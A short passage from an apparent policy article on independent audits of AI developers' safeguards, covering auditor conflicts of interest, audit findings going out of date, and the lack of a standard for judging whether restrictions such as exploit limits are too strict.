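Developers would probably pay for their own audits, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the companies they audit. An audit's conclusions also go out of date. An audit of Fable 5's cyber safeguards at its launch on June 9 would have been obsolete by July 1, when Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when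 the facts behind them change.

An auditor also needs a standard for judging a restriction. OpenAI's framework requires only that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so an auditor could confirm that the limit on exploits is strict enough but would have no agreed basis for finding it too strict. An auditor would have that basis if OpenAI's policy required it to choose the mildest rule that keeps the risk acceptable.
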